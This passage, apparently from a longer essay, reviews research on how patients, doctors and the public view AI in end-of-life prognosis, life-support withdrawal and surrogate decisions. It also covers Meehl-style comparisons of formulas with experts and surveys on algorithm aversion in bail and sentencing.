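The largest survey of patients suggests that people become more wary of AI as their health gets worse. For *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023. Among those who described their health as very poor, 56 per cent had a negative view of AI in medicine, compared with 7 per cent of those who described it as very good. Twenty-six per cent of the first group said they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them, compared with 50 per cent of the second.

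The survey can't show that people turn to humans when death is near. Just over half of the questionnaires came from radiology departments, where many patients are not seriously ill, and only 203 people rated their health as very poor. More than a quarter of those 203 were at African hospitals, where negative views of AI were more common in general. Busch and colleagues allowed for differences between hospitals and still found a large gap, so location isn't the whole explanation. They suggest that depression, which is more common in people with chronic illness, may make patients pessimistic about new technology, and that long experience of hospitals gives them more chances to be let down. Careless answers could also have had some effect in such a small group. If the questionnaire listed the worst option first, as the published results do, anyone who ticked the first box each time would appear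 to be both very ill and hostile to AI.

The same survey suggests that few patients want AI kept out of diagnosis. When asked who should make a diagnosis if an AI were about as accurate as doctors, 73 per cent said that the doctor and the AI should do it together, with the doctor making the final decision. Only 7 per cent wanted doctors to work without AI, and 4 per cent wanted the AI to work alone. The question did not cover prognosis, however, which many patients are less keen to hear than a diagnosis.

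Santos Teles, Bryl and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' Attitudes and Beliefs Toward Artificial Intelligence Use in Cancer Care*, surveyed 330 people with a history of cancer at clinics linked to a New York cancer centre. Patients were less comfortable with AI for prognosis than for any of the seven other uses listed, though 61.5 per cent were still comfortable with it, compared with 80 per cent for cancer screening. About half of all respondents worried about losing human interaction with their doctors, and nearly as many worried about medical errors.

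The low score for prognosis might have little to do with AI. Some patients may be uncomfortable with any estimate of how long they will live, and the survey didn't include a question about estimates from a doctor. Most of these patients also weren't dying. Although nearly three-quarters were receiving treatment, 84 per cent described their general health as good or better.

In *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, Postill, Dent and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Canadian residents, qualified doctors training in family medicine, and asked them to imagine an AI that could accurately predict how many weeks a patient had left. The residents mostly liked the idea, because they found it hard to answer questions about prognosis across many illnesses. They also insisted that the patient should choose whether to hear the answer, and some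 feared that knowing it would spoil the patient's remaining time.

One resident imagined that everyone could accept "this is the week it's going to happen" and prepare for it. The interviewers had described a tool with far more certainty than any existing model offers, so the residents may be less enthusiastic about a real one. They also spoke as potential users of the tool rather than as patients it would assess.

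### What "30 in 100" tells a patient

Suppose a woman with advanced cancer asks how long she has, and PiPS-B predicts "weeks". Of the 706 patients with that prediction in PiPS2, 209 lived for at least 56 days. Her doctor could truthfully say that about 30 in 100 patients like her live at least eight weeks.

If she has no other information, she can reasonably take this to mean that she has a 30 per cent chance of being alive in two months. She might also conclude that she will probably die shortly before then, but that doesn't follow. Of every 100 patients who got this answer, about 22 died within two weeks and 48 died between two and eight weeks. Half of them had died by day 31, but a quarter lived beyond day 65. The statement about two months is consistent with all of these outcomes, including her dying next week.

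"Patients like you" means patients for whom PiPS-B gave the same answer. They may have had a different cancer, and their chances of living 56 days ranged from almost 50 per cent to far lower. The model's own probability would be more specific to her if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 30 per cent of patients given a 30 per cent chance do survive. In PiPS2, the 56-day version of PiPS-B was well calibrated, while the 14-day version somewhat overestimated the chances of patients in one of the middle ranges. None of these figures shows how much of her remaining time she will spend awake and free of pain, or whether she will be able to leave her bed.

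Her daughter's wedding is in six weeks, and she wants to know if she will be there. The two-month figure doesn't answer that, but her doctor could work out from the median that fewer than half of these patients live for six weeks, and those who do may be too ill to attend. A good doctor would tell her that she might well miss the wedding and suggest bringing it forward, perhaps to next weekend at the hospice, which is much more useful to her than the number.

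Before giving a prognosis, the doctor would ask whether the patient wants to know and who should be with her. The doctor might begin by talking about the wedding and give the figures only if she asked. If she started to cry or changed the subject after hearing "weeks", the doctor could stop and come back the next day. The doctor would also examine her again a week later, because a new infection could make the first estimate useless.

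Patients and carers in the PiPS2 interviews found an answer in days, weeks or months the most meaningful, and one carer said she would rather hear "days or weeks" than a percentage. But "weeks" was right for only 48 per cent of the patients who got that answer from PiPS-B, and for 46 per cent of those who got it from the doctor and nurse. The doctor has to use the clearest word and also make sure the patient understands that it is wrong about half the time. The doctor could say "Probably weeks, but it could be days, and some people in your position live for several months", which would be easy to follow and accurate.

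Most of this doesn't require a human. A computer could ask whether a patient wants to know, or offer to stop, although it would have trouble noticing that she says yes because her husband is in the room. Many doctors handle these conversations badly. Several clinicians in the PiPS2 interviews admitted being vague, and a palliative care consultant said they might not challenge a patient's denial if it was helping the patient cope.

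### Making the estimate and delivering it

A patient who says she wants to hear her prognosis from her doctor may want the doctor to make the estimate, or may only want the doctor to be the one who tells her. Either can happen without the other. Her doctor can sit with her and explain an estimate from the prognostic model PiPS-B, or a hospital website can show her an estimate that her doctor typed in without seeing her.

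The patients in the PiPS2 interviews did not object to a computed estimate when a doctor explained it, although patients who cared mainly about who made the estimate should object. If they cared mainly about who delivered it, they should dislike the website even when a doctor made the estimate. To test these explanations, researchers would have to vary who makes the estimate separately from who delivers it, ideally among patients who had already said they wanted to know how long they had.

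An accurate prognosis doesn't require the same person to make the estimate and tell the patient. The doctor who has known a patient for ten years may be the right one to tell her, but the Chicago results suggest getting the estimate from someone else. Christakis and Lamont recommended asking a more detached and experienced doctor for a second opinion. An algorithm can provide one when no such doctor is available.

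A second opinion is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first, and PiPS-B's mistakes often differed from the clinicians'. Among the 1,484 patients in the direct comparison, the clinicians and the algorithm were both right for 685, only the clinicians were right for 229, and only the algorithm was right for 225. At least one of them was therefore right for 77 per cent of patients. Combining the two predictions doesn't directly give 77 per cent accuracy, because when they disagree there is no obvious way to tell which to believe. But the disagreement is still worth telling a patient about, because if her clinicians predict months and PiPS-B predicts weeks, she would be wise to sign her will now.

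Dividing the work has a drawback. A patient who hears a figure will probably ask where it came from and whether her doctor agrees, and the Canadian residents were uncomfortable with the idea of explaining to patients how an AI works. A doctor who can only repeat the computer's figure is not much better than the website. A doctor who disagrees with the figure has to decide whether to say so. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) used invented cases to test a separate question, how well doctors use such figures.

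Another problem is that some doctors won't give any estimate. The PiPS calculator is free online, but Stone and colleagues say that patients should not use it on their own. Patrick Stone, who led the study, explains in *Human intuition or algorithm*, a press release from the British end-of-life charity Marie Curie, that the results still need interpreting in the light of clinical judgement. A frightened person could easily misread them. The result could also come as a shock, because patients' own expectations tend to be too optimistic, as *Prognostic tools or clinical predictions*, a companion paper to PiPS2, points out. Leaving the calculator to professionals protects people like the woman of 92, who didn't want to know, but it doesn't help the man of 63, who had already asked his doctors and got no answer.

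## Withdrawing treatment and speaking for patients who cannot speak

Whether to continue treatment depends on the patient's wishes as well as the prognosis, but patients in intensive care can seldom express their wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports that at least 70 per cent of deaths in intensive care in the United States follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and that only about 5 per cent of patients can make that decision themselves. For the rest, a doctor forecasts whether the patient will recover, and a surrogate, usually a close relative, says what the patient would have wanted. An algorithm could take over either task.

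### When an AI doctor switches off life support

*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants in total. Most of the experiments used the same story, set in 2051. A man has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident, and a ventilator keeps him alive. A senior physician or an advanced AI reviews his data and concludes that he will most likely never regain consciousness. The doctor, human or robot, then either switches the ventilator off or leaves it on. Participants rated the decision from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning more moral approval.

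In the first experiment, with 628 English-speaking participants, approval for switching off the ventilator was 0.76 points lower when the robot did it. A Czech version with 301 participants found a gap of 0.52 points. Neither experiment found a significant difference when the ventilator was left on. In both, participants approved of switching it off more than of leaving it on, so they weren't opposed to letting the man die.

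In three more experiments, an adviser made a recommendation and a decider had to reconsider it before acting. In two of them, one in Finnish and one in English, the decider always switched the ventilator off. Participants approved most when a senior physician advised a junior one. When an AI advised, approval was 0.57 points lower in Finnish and 0.77 lower in English, whether a junior physician or a robot made the decision. The third experiment, with 1,154 participants, added a robot that acted on a human's advice, and also asked about leaving the ventilator on. Approval of switching it off again fell as machines took over more of the work, but approval of leaving it on did not. However, the effect of having a robot decide differed only just significantly between the two outcomes (p = 0.049), so people may also approve slightly less of a robot that keeps a patient alive.

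In another experiment, with 830 participants, the patient was awake. He was elderly and terminally ill, felt as if he was suffocating, and repeatedly asked the doctor to let him die. The doctor either never put him on a respirator, took him off one, gave him pain relief that also killed him, or deeply sedated him to end his life. The table shows how much more participants approved of the human than of the robot in this experiment and in the experiments that compared a single human doctor with a single robot.

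| Patient and doctor | What the doctor did | Extra approval for the human (points) |
|---|---|---|
| In a coma, English-speaking participants | Switched the ventilator off | 0.76 |
| In a coma, Czech participants | Switched the ventilator off | 0.52 |
| In a coma, either group | Left the ventilator on | No significant difference |
| Awake and asking to die | Took him off the respirator | 0.29 (not significant) |
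| Awake and asking to die | Any of the other three methods | More than 0.44 for each |
| In a coma, doctor described as competent | Switched the ventilator off | 0.15 (not significant) |
| In a coma, doctor described as competent | Left the ventilator on | 0.47 |

The paper's abstract and the University of Turku's press release, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less* (2025), both state that the gap disappears when a conscious patient asks for a lethal injection. But in the results, participants clearly approved less when a robot, rather than a human, ended the patient's life with drugs at his request. The gap fell short of significance only when the doctor took him off the respirator, and even that result is weak, because the data are compatible with anything from a slight preference for the robot to a 0.70-point preference for the human. The size of the gap also did not differ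 significantly across the four methods.

### What the pattern rules out

People marked the robot down for turning the ventilator off but not for leaving it on, which suggests that they don't dislike every decision a machine makes. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) makes the same argument about earlier experiments, in which people objected to a robot nurse that forced medication on a patient but not to one that disobeyed an order to do so. The ventilator results also suggest that people object to more than a machine having the final say, because even when a junior doctor made the final decision, approval was lower if an AI had recommended it.

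The pattern is still compatible with a concern about accuracy, because the two possible mistakes are so different. If the doctor wrongly leaves the ventilator on, someone can switch it off next month. If the doctor wrongly switches it off, a man who might have woken up is dead. Switching off is the better choice only if:

chance of recovery < harm of prolonging a hopeless coma ÷ (harm of prolonging a hopeless coma + harm of ending a life that would have recovered)

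Suppose someone thinks ending a recoverable life is 99 times as bad as prolonging a hopeless coma. They should then accept switching off the ventilator only if the chance of recovery is below 1 per cent. If a doctor they trust says recovery is very unlikely, they might put the chance at half a per cent and approve. If an AI they trust less says the same, they might put it at 3 per cent and object. They would not object to the AI leaving the ventilator on. An AI that only gave advice would bother them nearly as much as one that made the decision, because the forecast would still come from the AI.

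Laakasuo and colleagues tested whether perceived competence mattered by telling 1,089 participants either that the doctor's colleagues praised its precise work or that the doctor made constant mistakes. When the human and the robot were both competent, the gap between them for switching off the ventilator almost vanished, as the accuracy explanation predicts, but a new gap opened for leaving it on. Participants judged a competent robot that kept the patient alive about as harshly as an incompetent human who did the same, which a fear of fatal mistakes can't explain.

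The patient who was awake is also a problem for this explanation. He was dying and had asked to die, so the chance of waking from a coma was irrelevant, yet participants still preferred the human for most methods. They may have worried about other errors, such as a robot misunderstanding his request. Perceived competence probably explains only part of the gap. Laakasuo and colleagues describe the experiments as exploratory because none of their hypotheses were consistently supported.

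In the last experiment, all 1,097 participants read about a competent AI that switched off life support and said its past predictions had been much better than a single senior doctor's. Its stated accuracy varied from 77 to 97 per cent, and it said either that its method was easy to explain or that it wasn't. Approval was 0.21 points higher when the method was easy to explain. The researchers estimated that an AI without an easily explained method would need to be about 12 percentage points more accurate to get the same approval. The effects of accuracy and explainability were both small, and without a human doctor for comparison, the experiment can't show whether either would make people approve of an AI as much as a doctor.

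Better performance seems to matter more in some other medical decisions. Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024), in *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, asked people who should decide which patients have the most urgent need. This decision can still lead to a death, but it doesn't involve withdrawing treatment. Participants generally thought computer programs were less biased and less prone to error than human staff, and they preferred the program when it performed better.

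### How often relatives guess right

The story of the man in the coma doesn't mention what he would have wanted, which is one of the first things doctors would ask in a real hospital. If he had left written instructions, called an advance directive, the doctors should follow them. Otherwise his surrogate should make the choice he would have made, a standard that lawyers call substituted judgement. If nobody knows enough about his wishes to do that, the surrogate should choose whatever is best for him.

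Researchers test surrogates by giving a patient an invented scenario, such as a long coma after a stroke, and asking which treatments the patient would want. They separately ask the surrogate to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Those whom the patient had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin who had the role by default, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

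*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reports that agreement between patients and surrogates ranged from 33 to 100 per cent across studies, with a median of 71. It also includes a small 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate, so such conversations may sometimes help.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which surrogates were wrong in a third to a half of cases. A surrogate who was wrong half the time on yes-or-no questions would do no better than chance. Surrogates in the 2006 review did better, averaging about two-thirds right.

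A stricter comparison allows for how predictable the answers are. Statisticians use a measure called kappa:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

"Chance" here means the agreement expected if the surrogates gave the same number of yeses and noes but distributed them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

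In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 195 of 200 patients said they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Their surrogates also said yes in 195 cases, and 96 per cent of the pairs agreed. But because nearly everyone wanted the drug, pairing patients and surrogates at random would have produced about 95 per cent agreement, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.18. A stranger who answered yes for every patient would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time, more often than the surrogates were.

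The 68 per cent average doesn't measure how much surrogates know about the patient, because the score they could get by guessing depends on how evenly patients' answers were split. It also probably overstates how well surrogates do in real hospitals. They answered these questions calmly, about someone who could still speak, while a frightened relative outside an intensive care unit may find it harder to think clearly. Asking the doctor instead would not help, because several studies have found that doctors predict patients' wishes less accurately than surrogates do.

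### How a patient preference predictor works

If a stranger who always gives the most common answer can predict a patient's wishes as well as a relative can, a computer that uses the most common answer for each kind of patient might do better. This is the idea behind the patient preference predictor. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, give the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. Nobody knows whether he would want antibiotics. His doctor enters his illness, age, sex, education and ancestry into a computer, which looks up how similar people answered when researchers asked them about the same situation. If 90 per cent of them would refuse antibiotics, that is strong evidence that he would too.

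No database of this kind existed, so Shalowitz and colleagues tested a much cruder rule that used only the patient's medical situation. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. Where a scenario gave no figure, the rule relied on whether the patient's chances were described positively or negatively. Across the same scenarios, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and surrogates were right in 78.4 per cent. Both figures are higher than the 68 per cent average, probably because these scenarios were easier.

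A rule like this can never be more accurate than the size of the majority allows. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which 75 per cent of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Predicting refusal for everyone would be right for that 75 per cent and wrong for the other 25. A model that divides people into groups can do better, because it can predict the majority answer in each group:

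accuracy = sum, over all groups, of (the group's share of patients × the majority's share within the group)

Suppose the model can identify, perhaps by religion, a fifth of patients of whom 85 per cent want to be kept alive, while 90 per cent of the rest would refuse treatment. The overall share who would refuse is still 75 per cent, but the model would be right for 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 90 = 89 per cent of patients. If it divided patients into two equal groups, of whom 90 and 60 per cent would refuse, it would predict refusal for both and still be right for only 75 per cent. So extra facts about patients improve the predictions only if they identify a group in which most people want something different from the majority of patients. Facts that don't improve the predictions could still be useful to a relative, who might feel much less certain after hearing 60 per cent than 90.

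Even the better of these hypothetical models would always give the wrong answer for patients who disagree with most people like them. In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed the personalised patient preference predictor to help with this problem. Its developers would train a model on information about the patient or text she had written. If she later lost the ability to decide, her doctor or surrogate would describe the choice and the model would predict her answer. Prince and colleagues suggest that it might also predict how much weight she would give to her family's views, and whether she would want anyone to use an AI to predict her wishes.

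*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) objects that a language model trained on a patient's messages learns to write like her, which doesn't mean it can predict what she would choose. Thousands of texts about football and lunch may contain nothing about ventilators. The prediction is more trustworthy if she wrote about her religion, her attitude to risk or a friend's death in intensive care. But if she once wrote that she would never want to live like that friend, her husband could find the message with an ordinary search and wouldn't need a model to interpret it.

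In June 2026, Prince and colleagues still described the personalised predictor as hypothetical. The most relevant evidence on performance comes from models that predict how patients who can still speak will describe their own health after treatment, which is easier to check. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024) reviewed these models and found that their performance was poor to moderate. The patient's own answers to an earlier questionnaire were often the most useful information, but many unconscious patients will never have filled one in.

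A model that predicts patients' treatment choices will always be hard to test, because nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether it was right. Researchers can compare its predictions with what patients said while healthy, but patients might have changed their minds since. Prince and colleagues cite research suggesting that only about 70 per cent of patients' preferences about end-of-life care stay the same over time. A model could therefore predict patients' earlier answers perfectly and still often be wrong about what they would want now.

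### What doctors, patients and relatives think

*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany. The doctors imagined a program in their hospital's computer system that predicted what a patient without a valid advance directive would want. The program would only help doctors and surrogates decide. The doctors were hesitant but didn't reject the idea, and they thought it might make the decision less stressful for surrogates. Over 70 per cent fully agreed that they would want to be able to follow the steps behind a prediction.

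They were more favourable towards ethics counselling, in which trained staff discuss a difficult case with the medical team and the family. One doctor valued it as a chance to pause and ask whether the treatment was helping and whether the patient wanted it. A predictor can help with only part of this, so a doctor could reasonably want both a predictor and counselling.

When asked about benefits, 122 doctors mentioned faster decisions and 88 mentioned objectivity. The most common worry, raised by 146, was that the program would dehumanise the decision. Another 55 feared that doctors would rely on it too much, and 46 feared wrong predictions. The worries about dehumanisation and wrong predictions overlap, so these counts don't show that the doctors cared far more about humanity than accuracy. Benzinger and colleagues' examples of dehumanisation include comments that the program would generalise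 too much and that it might capture only the most typical patients, which are also worries about wrong predictions. One doctor pointed out that many healthy people can't imagine living with a disability, while disabled people often report a good quality of life and want every available treatment. A program trained mainly on healthy people's answers could lead doctors to let a disabled patient die against her wishes.

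The survey recruited doctors online, so they may have been more comfortable with technology than most of their colleagues. Benzinger and colleagues also point out that the views of patients and relatives matter more than those of doctors. They cite a 2016 survey by Wendler and colleagues in which patients supported a predictor if it made decisions more accurate and easier for their families, but preferred to follow the surrogate if the two disagreed.

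Relatives seem to like the idea too, as long as they stay in charge. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had acted as surrogates, of whom 21 supported using a predictor. The other five wouldn't use one because they had decided based on what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen. Many thought surrogates should control how the decision was made, even if the patient would have preferred something else. They also worried that hospitals might use predictions as an excuse to refuse expensive care, or that the predictions might be biased against minorities. So few interviews can't show how common these views are, but some relatives clearly want a say for reasons other than their ability to guess what the patient would have chosen.

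### Accuracy and the relative's authority

The main argument for using an algorithm to predict patients' choices is that a surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. If that is the surrogate's only job, the decision should follow the most accurate prediction. Suppose a future algorithm were right for 85 patients in every 100 and relatives for 70. If relatives decided, 15 more patients in every 100 would get treatment they would have refused, or die without treatment they would have wanted. Respect for the patient therefore seems to require using the algorithm, even if that seems cold to the family.

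One objection is that a prediction based on other people can't respect her as an individual. Benzinger and colleagues distinguish two meanings of autonomy. If autonomy means making her own decision, neither the predictor nor her husband can give her that, because she is unconscious. If it means being treated in line with her own values, the more accurate prediction serves it better. They also cite Jardas and colleagues, who argue that a statistical prediction violates a patient's autonomy only if nobody adds anything to it. A husband who knows that his wife changed her mind after her sister's death can correct the prediction.

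A better reply is that relatives have authority for reasons other than accuracy. Shalowitz and colleagues list respect for the family and the effect on the family, alongside the wishes the patient might have had for a particular treatment and for a particular person to decide. If a patient would have said "let my husband decide, even if he gets it wrong", overruling him with a more accurate prediction also goes against her wishes.

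It is uncertain how many people feel this way. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* (2026) combined four studies and estimated that 54 per cent of patients would prefer their surrogates to decide for them. One study reported 2 per cent, and without it the estimate rises to 71 per cent. The studies also didn't offer a predictor as an option, so patients who wanted their family to decide may only have preferred them to doctors.

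A woman who chose her husband as her surrogate because she thought he would know what she wanted might change her mind if she heard the finding that chosen surrogates are no more accurate than default ones. But the finding gives her no reason to reconsider if she chose him because she loves him and he will have to live with the decision.

The family's own interests are a weaker basis for authority. Many relatives would welcome help. A review of 2,854 surrogates by Wendler and Rid, reported by HealthDay, found that making these decisions often caused distress lasting months and sometimes years. Prince and colleagues point out that some families also prolong treatment out of guilt or unrealistic hopes of recovery. A son's guilt deserves sympathy, but it isn't a good reason to keep his mother on a ventilator she would have hated.

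Relatives may also want to know what would be best for the patient, which a predictor of her choices can't tell them. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates, mostly white and educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on what the patient would have preferred. Under the usual legal standard, relatives should follow the patient's wishes if these are well known, even if they think something else would be better for her. But where the evidence about her wishes is weak, someone has to judge whether another month of treatment would do her any good, and her family may be well placed to help.

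On present evidence, patients who side with a relative over a predictor don't give up any accuracy, because the crude rule and the surrogates were right almost equally often. When two equally accurate advisers disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is right half the time over many cases. Choosing the relative is therefore not algorithm aversion in the strict sense. Even if a predictor proved more accurate, a patient might still care more about who decides.

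Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in an advance directive whether they want a surrogate or a predictor to decide. That would respect either preference, but many people never write a directive. For them, the most sensible default is probably to show the prediction to a relative and let the relative decide. If the prediction is that 90 per cent of similar patients would refuse a ventilator, a daughter who wants one for her father should be able to say what makes him different, for example that he told her he wanted to see her baby born.

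The argument from the relative's authority doesn't apply to a patient who has no family or friends to speak for her. A doctor or committee then has to guess what she would want. Doctors tend to guess worse than relatives, so a predictor could be most useful for patients like her. It might also be least reliable for them, because they may differ from most of the people who answered the surveys.

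## The view that the preference is a mistake about accuracy

Someone who wants a human to decide because they think the human is more likely to be right may be mistaken about the facts. On this view, people who refuse an algorithm when lives are at stake are like nervous flyers who drive instead. They want to survive, as everyone does, but misjudge which option is safer.

### Formulas against experts

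Evidence for this view dates back to 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The book covered about twenty studies that compared experts with a simple statistical rule at tasks such as predicting which students would fail or which parolees would reoffend. The experts almost never did better. By 1996, Meehl and William Grove had counted 136 such studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of them, the experts were in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. The prognostic model PiPS-B, which did about as well as experienced palliative care teams, would count as another tie.

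So someone who knows only that a formula exists for a task shouldn't expect human judgement to beat it. Reisch and Sunstein give two reasons why formulas tend to do well: they are often free of the biases that distort human judgement, and they give the same answer whenever the facts are the same. Consistency alone can improve accuracy. In 1970 another psychologist, Lewis Goldberg, fitted formulas to the past diagnoses of individual clinicians, so that each formula copied the weight one clinician gave to each test score. The formulas were usually slightly more accurate than the clinicians. They contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, and did better only because they applied each clinician's own policy without lapses.

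Inconsistency also proves that somebody is wrong, even when nobody can tell who. Suppose two judges read the same 100 appeals, and in 20 of them one judge would overturn the conviction and the other wouldn't. If every appeal has one right answer, each disagreement contains one mistake, so the judges make at least 20 mistakes in their 200 decisions:

lowest possible average error rate = share of cases in which the judges disagree ÷ 2

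The judges' disagreements here imply an error rate of 10 per cent, before counting any cases that both judges get wrong. An algorithm avoids such disagreements but may still make mistakes. The calculation fails if a case has more than one acceptable answer, and many lawyers would say that a decision about mercy does.

The best-known figures from a court concern bail, one of Sunstein and Gaffe's main examples. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used the records of several hundred thousand New York City defendants to train an algorithm to predict who would fail to return to court if released before trial. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest one per cent. In simulations, letting the algorithm choose whom to release cut crime (here mainly failure to appear) by up to 25 per cent without jailing more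 people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 42 per cent without increasing crime.

Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if free. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem partly by starting with people released by lenient judges. They had the algorithm choose which of these people to jail until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate, then compared the remaining crime with the crime under the stricter judge. This works because the judges received similar mixes of cases. The gains are still simulated, and a working court might not achieve them. No comparable figure exists for appeals, for the same reason that an innocent appellant can't find out his chances.

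### What the wrong choice would cost

If an algorithm were better than human judges at spotting wrongful convictions, preferring the judges would lead to more innocent people being executed. In an invented example, 2,000 people appeal against death sentences and 100 of them are innocent. The judges and the algorithm would each overturn 150 convictions, so neither is more lenient.

| Reviewer | Innocent people who win | Innocent people who lose | Guilty people who win |
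|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 50 of 100 | 50 | 100 of 1,900 |
| Algorithm | 65 of 100 | 35 | 85 of 1,900 |

The cost of choosing the judges is:

extra innocent people who lose = innocent appellants × (algorithm's success rate with them − judges' success rate with them)

The algorithm would save 100 × (0.65 − 0.50), or 15, more innocent people than the judges would. The judges would also let 15 more guilty people escape punishment, so a voter who worried only about that should want the algorithm too. Anyone who still prefers the judges has to give a reason that outweighs the deaths of 15 innocent people.

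In practice, the voter would never see this table. She would hear a claim, perhaps from the company selling the algorithm, that it would save 65 of the 100. Suppose she thinks that if the claim is false, the algorithm would save only 40, ten fewer than the judges. If p is the chance that the claim is true, the algorithm is the better bet only when:

15 × p > 10 × (1 − p)

This requires p to be above 40 per cent. If she puts p at 30 per cent, she is right to choose the judges, even if the claim later turns out to be true. A baseline preference for humans can therefore rest on a sensible guess. It becomes a mistake about accuracy if she has no good reason for such a low figure, or if she keeps to it after seeing good evidence that it is too low.

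### Why people might underrate algorithms

Sunstein and Gaffe attribute algorithm aversion to several causes, not all of which are mistakes about accuracy. People may not know why algorithms perform well, or may believe that a good doctor has knowledge that no algorithm could use. They also forgive a human's error more easily than an algorithm's. But they may also want to keep control of the decision, or feel that it is wrong for a machine to judge a person, and neither reason depends on accuracy.

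The clearest evidence of a mistake comes from how people react to an algorithm's errors. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, participants could earn money by backing the forecasts of either a statistical model or a human. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen some of its errors, were less likely to back it than those who hadn't, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. This reaction, which is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, is hard to defend on grounds other than accuracy, because the forecasts concerned things like how well business students would do, and the participants were giving up their own money.

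An algorithm that heard appeals would face the same reaction. The first time it rejected an appeal from someone who later proved innocent, the case would probably be in the news for months, and many people would conclude that machines can't be trusted with such decisions. Human courts have wrongly upheld many death sentences, but few people conclude from this that humans shouldn't be judges.

The belief in special human knowledge is harder to dismiss. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will probably go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula. A doctor who knows that a patient has stopped taking her tablets, or a judge who knows that a particular police officer has lied before, may be in the same position. But experts can come to see such exceptions where there are none. If a doctor overrules a formula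 in 30 cases and has a good reason in only five of them, her patients might be better off if she never overruled it.

It is hard to identify the cause of the preference from the preference alone. Sunstein and Gaffe list bail as an example both of moral and emotional qualms about algorithms and of high confidence in human judges. A person who tells a pollster that a judge should decide on bail could have either reason, or both. One way to separate them is to give people information about performance and see whether they change their minds.

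### Whether information changes people's choices

In the six-country survey by Kaiser and colleagues, describing the algorithm's data changed the result by 11 percentage points, compared with 3 for describing the human's expertise. This difference makes sense if most people already have some idea of what a doctor or judge knows but very little idea of what goes into an algorithm.

Ignorance therefore seems to explain part of the preference, but Kaiser and colleagues conclude that information alone has a relatively modest effect. Their survey is a weak test of the accuracy view, because respondents learned what data the algorithm used but not how often it was right. A patient might hear that an algorithm draws on the records of 100,000 people and still assume that her doctor is right more often.

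Of the other factors in the survey, past experience with algorithms had the strongest link with people's answers. People whose experience had been good preferred the human until they read about the algorithm's data, and then preferred the algorithm. Perhaps they had learned from experience that algorithms work. But people who already like technology may use it more and remember it more favourably, in which case the experience didn't cause their preference for the algorithm.

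Sunstein and Reisch (2023), in *Do People Like Algorithms?*, describe a smaller preliminary study that found a larger shift. People split about evenly at first, then moved strongly towards the algorithm after reading a brief account of its data. In their later paper, though, a significant number of people were unmoved by such information. An average shift of 11 points could therefore combine some people who change their minds completely with others whom no description will persuade.

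Bambauer and Risch, in *Worse Than Human?*, came closer to testing accuracy. They told some of their roughly 4,000 American respondents how the human and the algorithm compared on errors, speed and cost. When the error rates were unknown and everything else was equal, 65 per cent chose the human. The share was 60 per cent when respondents learned that both had a low error rate, and 64 per cent when both had a high one.

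If people preferred humans only because they believed humans make fewer mistakes, telling them that the two were equally good should have reduced the share choosing a human to about 50 per cent. At most, the share fell a third of the way, from 65 per cent to 60. Some respondents may not have believed what the survey told them. If they did, a minority appear to want a human for reasons other than accuracy, which is roughly how Bambauer and Risch interpret the result.

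These reasons were not very strong, however, since respondents readily switched to the algorithm when it was faster, cheaper or more accurate. That counts against the idea that most people firmly object in principle to machines making decisions about them. But cost affected their choices even more than accuracy did, which is a problem for the accuracy view too, because people whose main concern was getting the right decision shouldn't have cared more about the price.

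The decisions were everyday ones, and the most serious was about a place in a clinical trial. Bambauer and Risch left out criminal sentencing because they thought people might have deeper commitments there and might not accept savings that came with more errors. Brookings similarly describes criminal trials and sentencing as settings where a human decision serves fairness and due process. Someone who would let an algorithm decide a traffic fine to save time could still refuse to let it decide on an execution.

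### When the performance figures are on the table

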